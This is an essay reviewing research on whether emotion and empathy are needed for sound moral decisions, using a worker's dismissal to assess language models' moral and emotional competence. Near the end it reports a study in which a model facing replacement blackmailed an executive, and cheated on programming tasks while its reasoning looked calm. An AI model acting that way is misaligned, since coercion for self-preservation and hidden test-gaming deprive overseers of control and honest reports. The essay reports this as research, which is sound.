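Later researchers found a problem with the dilemmas. Someone might agree to push the man because he cares about the five, because the rule against killing means little to him, or because he is readier than most people to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* presents the CNI model, which separates these reasons by varying what the action would achieve and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. At the warehouse, one manager might dismiss the packer because he is worried about her overworked colleagues, and another because he doesn't mind dismissing people, but a single yes-or-no question would put them in the same group.

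### The trouble with the disgust experiments

Haidt's model prompted many experiments on disgust. Rotten food can disgust people even when they don't think anyone has done wrong, whereas anger usually involves that belief. If disgust from an unrelated source made people's moral verdicts harsher, this would be good evidence that emotion itself affects judgement. So experimenters exposed people to a foul-smelling spray, seated them at a filthy desk or showed them the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*, and then asked them to rate other people's misdeeds. In several experiments, these participants gave harsher ratings, sometimes only if they paid close attention to their own bodies.

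In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) collected 50 published and unpublished tests of whether incidental disgust makes moral judgements harsher. On average, it did so by only 0.11 standard deviations. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, a sign that journals had preferred positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected statistically for missing studies, the effect disappeared. That correction relies on guesses about studies nobody has seen, but experiments with 87 and 510 participants in a newer paper, *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, gave substantial support to the hypothesis that incidental disgust has no effect on moral ratings.

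Some link between disgust and morality remains. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) combined data from 72,443 people and found that more easily disgusted people tend to judge more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. But this could have several causes. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may feel disgusted more often because they notice other people's dirty habits more, or that political conservatism may contribute to both. Mancini (2025) considers the debate unresolved because it's unclear whether people who call an injustice disgusting feel physical disgust or are only using a strong word.

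The failed experiments are evidence against the view that whatever a person happens to feel determines their verdict. They provide much less evidence about feelings that the case itself arouses. The supervisor judges well if he ignores a bad smell in his office, because it has no bearing on whether he should dismiss the packer. But his sadness when she describes her husband's death is a response to something that does matter to the decision.

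Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman that comes closer to testing feelings of that kind. Participants read about situations in which somebody could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Their beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy did. Emotion might still have influenced those beliefs, but the result weakens the view that people simply go with their strongest feeling.

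Haidt's broader claim about intuition could still be right, because an intuition needn't be an emotion. An experienced manager may see immediately that a case is unusual, as a chess player sees that a position is dangerous, without being able to explain how. If most moral intuitions are like this, people judge quickly and without conscious reasoning, but feeling may play a smaller part than Haidt's example of revulsion suggests.

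### When empathy favours one person

Critics of empathy most often cite an experiment in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995). Participants learned about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for help, and could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with greater need. Participants encouraged to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her up than those who had listened to her story more objectively. In a separate experiment, people sharing out tasks or resources also favoured someone they felt empathy for.

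Many of those who favoured the person they felt for agreed that this was less fair. They still had a sense of justice, but their feeling for that person outweighed it. Psychopathy seems to involve a different problem, in which people know the rule but feel too little to follow it. Like the participants, a supervisor with the packer crying in front of him could know that he was being unfair to others and still make an exception for her.

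Batson uses "empathy" to mean compassionate feeling for someone in need, which is closer to empathic concern than to affective empathy. This is a problem for Bloom, because it suggests that the concern he recommends can also distort decisions. Decety (2021) concludes more modestly from Batson's work that empathy can conflict with justice by making people partial to an individual.

Partiality isn't always wrong, and neither is moving someone up a list. If a sympathetic listener learned that Sheri was in more pain than her file showed, moving her up might be right. The experiment is informative because the participants knew that other children needed help more. In a real warehouse, a supervisor often won't know whether his sympathy has helped him notice a need that the records missed or made him exaggerate one.

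Bloom's complaint that people care more about one baby in a well than about many nameless victims has held up less well in recent tests. Psychologists call this preference the identifiable-victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied it using charitable donations and tried to correct it. When they taught people about the inconsistency, people gave less to the identified victim but no more to the others, so total giving fell. This finding became a popular warning against asking people to think too hard about their sympathies.

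But a replication by Maier and colleagues (2024), which FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* records as a failure, found no identifiable-victim effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley had found a weak average correlation of 0.05. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the estimate was close to zero.

A related finding did not hold up in a later test either. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people were most willing to help a single victim whose name and picture they had seen. In a similar test in 2019, 1,835 American adults said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give to help either one sick child or eight. Neither the number of children nor the inclusion of names and pictures made a detectable difference. Participants did offer slightly less when the researchers described the children as Russian.

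These results weaken the claim that a name and a photograph distort people's generosity, but they don't suggest that people are impartial. People offered about the same for eight children as for one, which is odd if each child matters equally, although the $5 limit may have hidden a difference. The lower offers for Russian children also fit Bloom's worry about favouring one's own group. And small donations to strangers are a poor guide to how a manager would decide about a packer he has worked beside for six years, especially as he knows her colleagues too.

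### From people to other deciders

Even if better studies confirmed that people can't make sound moral decisions without emotion, that wouldn't show that machines need emotion too. People need sleep to drive safely, for example, but self-driving cars don't. Studies of patients with brain damage can show what the damaged part does for people, who may have no other way to do the same job once they lose it. These studies can't show whether a system that never had that part would do the job differently or not at all.

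If Koenigs and colleagues are right, emotion helps people decide what to do when two rules conflict. A machine deciding about the packer would also need some way to weigh her loss against her colleagues' extra work, but it might learn one from people's judgements.

The same caution applies to using this evidence to defend machines. Psychopathic offenders who pass a moral test still get angry and enjoy things, and they grew up among people who praised and punished them. The patients with brain damage had felt guilt and compassion for most of their lives before they lost them. Their near-normal answers may depend on the emotions they still have, or on what they learned from earlier ones. We also can't learn anything about software from the failure of the disgust experiments.

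Supporting the stronger claim, that every decider needs emotion, requires showing that emotion supplies something that information, instruction and practice can't. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that frontal brain damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. This may be because teaching can't make up for missing feeling, but the damage also makes people insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, so they may have trouble learning from any kind of mistake, moral or not.

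More convincing evidence would come from people who had lacked empathic feeling since early childhood but had normal intelligence, memory and self-control. If they kept misjudging unfamiliar cases even after repeated explanation, feeling would look much harder to replace. For instance, they might learn the rule about bereavement but never see why it should also cover the packer whose daughter is dying. This evidence would still be only about human learning, but it would give some reason to expect other unfeeling learners to struggle too.

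Researchers could also test machines directly. The stronger claim would gain some support if several systems built in very different ways all had the full facts but failed at the same kind of weighing, and more training didn't help. It would gain more if adding something that worked like emotion fixed the problem, although engineers would still have to show that the addition worked because the system felt something. But a single system without feelings that reliably made sound decisions in such cases would refute the claim, at least for verdicts.

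## Whether language models track moral considerations

Researchers have begun to test language models, mostly on short written dilemmas. The simplest tests compare a model's verdict with people's verdicts. Suppose a model reads about the packer and recommends keeping her on. Julia Haas and colleagues, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (the 2026 *Nature* paper that Joshua May co-wrote), argue that an acceptable answer like this shows moral performance but doesn't establish competence.

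One reason is what they call the facsimile problem. A model may have read thousands of sympathetic accounts of bereaved workers. It could reproduce the accounts' usual conclusion, and even their usual reasons, without the death affecting how it reached its recommendation.

Moral considerations also interact. A bereavement is a reason to let a packer work slowly for a while, but if she drove a forklift, it would also be a reason to take her off it. A model may handle a fact correctly in one case but go wrong in another, where other facts change what it implies. And reasonable people disagree about how much weight each consideration deserves. Some would give more to the packer's six good years and others to her colleagues' extra work, so a test can't always count one verdict as correct. Haas and colleagues think models with many different users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments.

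They recommend adversarial tests, which use cases designed to expose a model that is only imitating. At the warehouse, a tester might write one message in which a packer uses the language of grief about a husband who died in 2009, and another in which a packer mentions only that she has been sleeping in a chair at the hospice since March. A model that reacts only to familiar phrases would excuse the first packer and overlook the second. Passing such tests can't prove that a model isn't imitating in some subtler way, but it rules out cruder explanations of its success.

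### Finding what matters in a messy account

Kilov and colleagues object that most tests spare the model the hardest part of the task, which is working out which details matter morally. Whoever writes a short dilemma leaves out nearly everything irrelevant, such as the weather and the furniture, uses loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking for a choice. Kilov and colleagues also think that predicting people's verdicts is a poor measure of moral reasoning, because a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat all their mistakes.

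The researchers asked which features of a situation matter morally, how much each one matters, why it matters, what to conclude overall, and what else one would need to know. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people answered these questions about 12 dilemmas from published collections. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or early 2025. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each question. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any question, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

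The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished everyday stories. The researchers took out morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. The statistical estimates imply that raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 41% of the time, compared with about 53% in the first experiment. Claude and Gemini also did worse at judging how much each feature mattered. But no model differed significantly from the lay people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion. Gemini was better than the lay people at noticing missing information.

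This should worry employers, because a personnel file is much more like the second experiment than the first. Most of it is rotas, training certificates and holiday requests, and the sentence about the hospice may be on page nine. A model that reasons well about a bereavement when someone points it out could still miss it in the file.

The experiments don't establish that the irrelevant detail caused the drop, though. The second set of scenarios was also new, whereas the models may have been trained on the published dilemmas. The human answers were unusually strong too, because the researchers picked the best of several for each scenario. The raters were lay people, who rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than anyone else's. Perhaps philosophical training makes little difference in everyday cases, or the raters couldn't recognise the difference it made.

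### What a marking scheme can measure

MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) is a collection of 1,000 dilemmas with rubrics written by philosophers. A rubric typically lists 10 to 30 things that an analysis of the dilemma should include or avoid, weighted by importance. An AI judge reads a model's analysis and answers yes or no to each item. The best models of the time scored surprisingly badly.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Menghang Zhu and Kilov's co-author Seth Lazar, argues that this comparison is unfair. The philosophers had to list everything that mattered, while the models had to write an analysis, which may have left out points they could identify. So Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task, having each one write its own rubric for 100 of the dilemmas. An AI judge then assessed how much of the human rubric each model's rubric captured.

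| Model | Score of its open answer (%) | Share of the human rubric its own rubric captured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know much more about what matters than their open answers show. The results for the four small models at the bottom of the table complicate this. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its open answers scored 18 points lower. The small model is unlikely to be the better moral reasoner. Listing considerations is probably fairly easy, and choosing among them and weighing them is harder. The capture score also doesn't account for how much importance the model gives each item. A rubric that listed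 the packer's bereavement with the lowest importance would still get full credit for including it.

The scoring was generous as well. The judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, only checked whether a human criterion made the same point as anything on the tested model's list, however differently the two were worded. In one sample, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 items for each dilemma, compared with about 23 in the human rubrics, and a longer list has more chances to match. When Zhu and Lazar used a numerical measure of text similarity instead, only about 54% of the human points had a close counterpart. That measure is crude and can miss matching points that are worded differently, but the gap between the two figures is too large to treat 89% as precise.

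The philosophers also left out points that the models raised, more than twice as many as the models left out. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist was a lifelong fan and might be biased, and suggested consulting an editor. Only the human rubric included the point that the rest of the band might be blameless. The largest group of the models' extra points, a little under half, concerned how to frame the decision and what practical steps to take. The models and the philosophers added about the same number of points about consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar admit that some of the models' additions may not count as moral considerations.

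They also argue that many of the human criteria were too demanding. One required an answer to "honestly" assess whether a small dormitory room was a suitable and humane place for a German shepherd. An answer from GPT-5.4 failed this criterion but passed the model-written version, which covered the dog's welfare and whether the dormitory was suitable. When two AI models rewrote 44% of the human criteria to make them more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

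Some of the original rubrics were probably too narrow, such as one that required an answer to mention that ignoring your therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. But specific points often make a thoughtful analysis stand out, and a more general rubric gives less credit for them. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%, so an employer couldn't use such a test to choose between them.

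Zhu and Lazar point out that no people wrote analyses under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether the original scores were bad. A good manager with half an hour to write about the packer might easily leave out a third of a philosopher's list. Zhu and Lazar also say that the rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it. For a worker facing dismissal, whether the recommendation follows matters more than whether the analysis was complete.

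### Being swayed by the wrong things

A good decision-maker also has to ignore things that don't matter. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by putting short emotional stories before moral questions. A model might read about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before a question about whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. The researchers left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. By that standard, the packer's bereavement is a moral consideration, unlike a bad smell in the packing hall.

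After unpleasant stories, one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, became over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option in clear-cut cases. Pleasant and neutral stories also made it do worse, so part of the drop came from adding any story at all. Across all the models, the largest difference between the effects of unpleasant and neutral stories was somewhat over 10 points. Two other small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, also shifted. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of questions.

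Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger for two of them. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that trouble with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which might influence the user's decision. The question was what the user should do, but the model predicted what someone in a bad mood would do. A model that made the same mistake about the packer might recommend dismissal because a tired manager would probably choose it.

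It isn't clear that people have the same fault. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, and others in which disgust affected people's opinions. But they didn't test any people, and Landy and Goodwin found that incidental disgust has little or no effect on people's moral judgements. If that holds for other irrelevant feelings, small models have a weakness that most people lack. Shaw and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from stories in which a bad experience excuses bad behaviour.

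People have other biases, and models may have them more strongly, as Cheung and colleagues reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Replacing a manager with an equally biased model would make no difference in that respect, but a model with a stronger bias would make worse decisions, and every warehouse using it would have the same bias.

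### Whether the choices fit together

If a manager thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than disrespect, he should also think cruelty is worse than disrespect. Judgments that fit this pattern are called transitive. Someone whose choices aren't transitive can't be ranking the options by how wrong they are.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models between January and April 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model pairs of one-sentence descriptions of misdeeds, such as one that hurt somebody physically and one that was disloyal, and asked which was worse. Seven kinds of misdeed made 21 pairs. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, so each model made 12 sets of 21 choices.

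In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's preferred answers fitted a single ranking from most to least wrong. Only 8 of those sets also had at least 90% probability on every choice, and GPT-5.2 produced six of them. Still, 36 out of 60 is much better than guessing, because if a model chose at random in each of the 21 pairs, its choices would fit a ranking in only about 1 in 400 sets.

The effect of presentation order is more worrying. When the researchers swapped which misdeed came first, the ranking changed or broke down in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven kinds of misdeed before the swap and second from last after it. Even a consistent ranking may not show that a model is weighing anything. If the seven kinds always appeared in the same order, a model that always chose the first misdeed in each pair would produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

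The instability disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's answers. Four of the five models then seemed to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, this average ranking didn't match any of the rankings from the individual sets.

Order and wording also affect people's moral judgements, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are affected more. They cite research in which people's moral choices were transitive once the analysis allowed for some natural variation. The test differed from everyday use because the models had to answer with a single digit and couldn't reason first. A manager asking about the packer would normally let the model explain its answer, which might make it more consistent.

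In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as software agents that had to act. In one of three scripted situations, the agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already turned down an upgrade for budget reasons. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each version 100 times.

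Changing only the wording could reverse a decision. In the most extreme case, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a particular action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one case. If a model judging dismissals were this sensitive to wording, the packer's job might depend on whether she wrote "my husband died" or "I lost my husband".

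But the models also responded to the stakes. As the extra cost to the elderly customer rose from a trivial fee to half the monthly pension, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan fell from 96% to 2%. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and situation wavered much as the stakes rose. So a model can respond sensibly to a moral consideration on average and still be unreliable in an individual worker's case.

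Libert and colleagues conclude that these agents lack the consistency an AI system needs before it can be aligned with human values. They used only three situations, which is a small basis for so broad a claim, as they partly acknowledge. They also designed the dilemmas so that either choice was defensible, and wording may easily change such a close decision. They tested no people, so it isn't clear how consistent a manager would have been.

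Some mistakes are harder to excuse because they happened after the researchers had removed the dilemma. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose to give a customer specific details after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It consistently favoured openness but didn't adjust when that preference no longer applied. A model with an equally firm preference for sparing bereaved workers might keep the packer on full shifts when she had asked for a few months off.

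### Evidence from inside the models

A model's outputs alone may never show whether it is only imitating, so some researchers study what happens inside it. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for text about one kind of wrongdoing, such as cruelty, with the lists for other kinds, and used the average difference as a marker of the corresponding moral concern.

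The researchers tested these markers on Reddit posts that people had labelled by the kind of moral concern each post expressed. The models received only the posts, but the markers still separated the concerns in line with human judgements. When the researchers added a marker to a model's internal numbers as it ran, its moral answers shifted predictably.

This evidence counts against the crudest version of the facsimile problem, in which a model only matches turns of phrase. These models seem to distinguish kinds of moral concern, and the distinction affects what they write. But the evidence doesn't show that they act for reasons in Purves and colleagues' sense, or that they give each concern the right weight. A model might represent cruelty accurately and still give more weight to a missed target.

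### Advice that sounds expert

Some evidence for models' moral ability comes from people's opinions of their advice. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. The advice may well have been good, but readers' ratings can't establish that the model had taken account of what mattered.

People readily see a mind behind fluent writing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls this linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and notes that knowing you are talking to a computer may not prevent it. Readers also have trouble telling what advice leaves out. If a model recommends a kind, well-phrased dismissal letter for the packer at the hospice, a manager who hasn't read page nine of the packer's file may think the advice wise.

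Kilov's raters may have been open to the same influence, as the researchers acknowledge when they mention that human and model answers differed in style. But three models wrote fluently and still did worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, which makes the result a little more convincing, unless the raters disliked how those models wrote.

### The packer's case and a workplace test

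None of these researchers tested dismissal decisions, so any conclusion about the packer is an extrapolation. If a manager gave a recent model a clear paragraph about her, the model would very probably mention her bereavement, her six good years, her colleagues' extra work and last year's dismissal. Even small models list such considerations well. It's less certain that a model would find the bereavement in a long file, or make the same recommendation if she had described it differently. We know least about whether it would give the bereavement the right weight.

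A workplace test would need realistic material that the model couldn't have seen in training. An employer could take old personnel files, remove the names, and leave in routine details such as rotas and arguments about parking. Some files should mention the decisive fact in only half a sentence. Others should omit it, so that a good answer would be to ask the worker what had happened before recommending anything.

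Anyone who judges a system by its decisions already has to vary the details of a case. These studies suggest including some irrelevant ones, such as the wording of the packer's message, its place in the file and a complaint about the smell in the canteen. If her shortfall lasted a year, or if one of her colleagues hurt his back doing her share, the case for keeping her on would be weaker, and any change in the recommendations should be in that direction. The findings of Libert and colleagues suggest running every version many times and reporting each case separately. Some versions should include a leading question from a manager, since one such question changed Luna's recommendation.

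People with experience of such decisions, including workers' representatives as well as managers, should mark the results without knowing who or what wrote them. They would have to mark the recommendation and how the considerations were weighed, as well as the list of considerations. Even where they disagreed about the verdict, they could count it as a fault if the model, given the same file, recommended dismissal in half its runs and a warning in the other half. Managers should take the same test in the time they would normally have.

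The employer would also have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model, because a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Kilov and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a study first published in 2025, and by 2026 Libert and colleagues were testing version 4.6. A manager may not notice that the model has changed if the interface looks the same.

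## What machines can do with emotion, and how people receive it

People who say a machine has no empathy may mean that it can't tell how the packer feels, that it can't reply to her kindly, that she wouldn't want its sympathy, or that it feels nothing itself. A language model might do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### Working out what someone feels

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In one question, you have a meeting in ten minutes when a colleague you like tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects, and he starts crying. The options include listening until he calms down and risking being late, cancelling the meeting to take him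 for a coffee, and telling him that the meeting is too important to miss. The models averaged 81% correct across the tests, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first validated them.

Experts chose the answers counted as correct for one test, and the designers of the others relied mostly on psychological theories of emotion and conflict. The models' training data probably included those theories, whereas most of the people were students or online workers. Some of the questions may also have been in the training data, since full lists for three of the tests are online. But the models did just as well on a test whose questions are under copyright, scoring 86% against 56% for people. ChatGPT-4 also wrote 105 new scenarios, and raters found that most of them were not very similar to any of the originals.

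So language models seem to have a good deal of cognitive empathy, at least in the sense that they can work out from a description what someone probably feels and what would help. The argument that sound decisions need cognitive empathy and machines lack it is therefore weak against these models, though still strong against scoring systems.

The tests are easier than a manager's job, because the question contains the relevant facts and the right answer is on the list. When models had to pick out the relevant facts from irrelevant ones, several of those Kilov and colleagues studied did worse than lay people. A test with one right answer for everybody also can't measure whether a model would notice that a particular person is unusual. Many bereaved people want time off, but the packer may dread an empty house and want to keep working.

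Inferring emotion from faces is much less reliable. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that facial movements are a poor guide to what someone feels. Angry people often don't scowl, and people who scowl may only be concentrating. Schlegel and colleagues mention that software now recognises emotion in video, audio and text about as accurately as people do. This doesn't contradict Barrett, because if people label the faces, software that agrees with them will repeat their mistakes. A camera system above the packing bench might flag the widow as hostile when she is squinting at a smudged address. Such errors are one reason some lawmakers have restricted emotion inference at work. Her written message is better evidence because she can say in it what is wrong.

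### Replying with compassion

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. Each account came with two replies, one by a person and one by GPT-4. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers, and participants didn't know who or what had written each reply. They gave the AI replies an average compassion score of 4.08 out of 5, and the human ones 3.50. In a later experiment, replies by trained volunteers from Toronto crisis helplines scored 3.47, against 4.08 for the AI. The AI's lead was larger when the account described a bad experience.

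The volunteers normally help people by telephone, but in the test they could not use their voices or ask questions. The participants also judged replies to somebody else, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge, and saw only one reply from each source to each account.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, covers eight studies that measured empathy. Raters generally found the AI replies at least as empathetic as the doctors'. In one study, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to online forum questions to be empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' answers. But ChatGPT's answers were also longer, and a doctor writing a brief, accurate reply to a stranger between appointments may not be trying to comfort them.

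Suppose the warehouse supervisor writes to the packer, "Sorry about your husband. Take two more weeks, I'll sort it out with head office," while a model with no say over her hours writes four warm paragraphs. Outside raters might well prefer the model's message, but the supervisor's helps her more because it gives her time off. These experiments measure how compassionate a reply seems, which matters when someone needs comfort, but not whether its author would make a fair decision about that person's job.

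### When people know it is a machine

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the supposed source of a reply matters. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People who believed a person had written to them found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Some of them suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI for help, and they thought less of the reply.

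According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers works, the label made almost no difference to replies that mainly expressed understanding. It counted against replies that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine understands them, but not that it is sad for them.

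Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a similar penalty when they told participants which replies came from an AI. In the comparison with crisis volunteers, the label cut the AI's lead from 0.83 points to 0.38. The AI kept some of its lead because participants were comparing different texts and still preferred the AI's wording. Rubin's participants judged AI-written text under either label, so wording gave the AI no advantage.

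When people can choose between empathy from a person and empathy from an AI, they tend to choose the person. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. They then picked a reply from a human deck or an AI deck. Their preference for the human deck was consistent but modest. They chose it in 57% of trials in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third.

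Yet they rated the AI's replies more highly after reading them. When undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, the AI led by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale of empathy. When the human replies came from Ovsyannikova's selected writers and crisis volunteers, it led by only 0.18. The third study also used different situations, half of them happy, so the quality of the human replies may not explain the whole change. Still, the smaller lead suggests that employers should be careful about which humans they compare a model with.

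In research by Rubin and colleagues, many participants chose to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Some would wait just for a person to read what they had written, even if no reply came. A better chatbot could hardly satisfy that wish. The wish for a human reader doesn't show that the packer is owed one, but it makes it less plausible that a hearing is only a way of collecting facts.

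Individuals also differ a good deal in how they receive expressions of empathy from machines. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user of a chatbot for stress said that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another found its message kind despite knowing it was automated.

### Emotion inside the model

When a model writes that it is sorry, it might only be reproducing a common phrase, or something inside it might work a little like sorrow. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for such internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. From these stories they derived a marker for each emotion, much like the markers for moral concerns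 that Yu and colleagues used.

The markers track more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The marker for fear rose as the dose went from safe to life-threatening, though the rest of the message stayed the same. In another test, a user wrote that their boss had fired them without warning after fifteen years, and the marker for "loving" rose just before the model replied.

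To test whether the markers affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was running. In a test scenario, an early version of the model learned that a new AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. When the researchers slightly strengthened the marker for desperation, the rate rose to 72%, and when they strengthened the marker for calm, it fell to zero. Strengthening the desperation marker also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a model's tone may not reveal the state driving its behaviour.

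*When emotion descriptors fail* describes a related study, *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, in which Wang and colleagues traced emotional writing to particular components inside language models.

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say that these don't imply any subjective experience. This caution is justified. A model that learns to predict text needs some representation of desperation to predict what a desperate character will do next, whether or not anybody is desperate. The same markers become active for the user, for a character in a story and for the assistant. If an active marker were a feeling, the model would be terrified whenever it wrote a convincing horror story. The researchers also found no lasting emotional state, since the markers mostly follow the passage at hand, whereas a widow's grief persists while she fills in an expenses form.

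None of this proves that the model feels nothing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. But method actors sometimes feel what they act, even if only briefly. These experiments show only what a state does, so someone who thinks that feeling requires a living body and someone who thinks that the right organisation is enough could agree about every result and still disagree about whether the model feels anything. Vaidya thinks that some emotions needn't be felt, though he doesn't count empathy among them.

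The result for the "loving" marker may be the most useful one for an employer. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint. The unaltered model's reply politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. Strengthening the marker produced a reply that the user's art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding", while weakening it made the reply blunter. A friend who cared about the user would try to relieve the fear without encouraging the delusion, so whatever the marker represents is closer to a warm manner than to empathic concern.

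At work, the manager is often the one consulting the model, and the packer may never communicate with it. If extra warmth makes a model more agreeable to whoever is asking, it could make the model worse at telling a manager that his plan to dismiss the packer is unfair, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Workers' reactions to machine managers

Mingyu Li and T. Bradford Bitterly of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied trust in AI managers. In their survey of delivery riders, those managed by AI saw their management as less kind, warm and caring, and trusted it less, than those managed by a mix of humans and AI. In an experiment, people became keener to switch away from AI management after imagining themselves in a traffic accident. In another, people saw an AI manager as more of a problem when they had to ask for bereavement leave than when they wanted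 a holiday.

The survey can't show that the AI caused the riders' distrust, because companies that leave management entirely to software may also treat riders worse in other ways. The comparison between bereavement leave and a holiday is more informative, because a general dislike of AI managers would apply to both requests. People must have been objecting to something about the bereavement request in particular. That request also closely resembles the packer's situation, although the participants only imagined theirs.

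Earlier research found a similar divide. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people about managerial decisions made by either an algorithm or a person. Participants thought the algorithm about as fair as the person at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found that people regard algorithmic personnel decisions as less fair than human ones because they think algorithms reduce a person to numbers and ignore the context.

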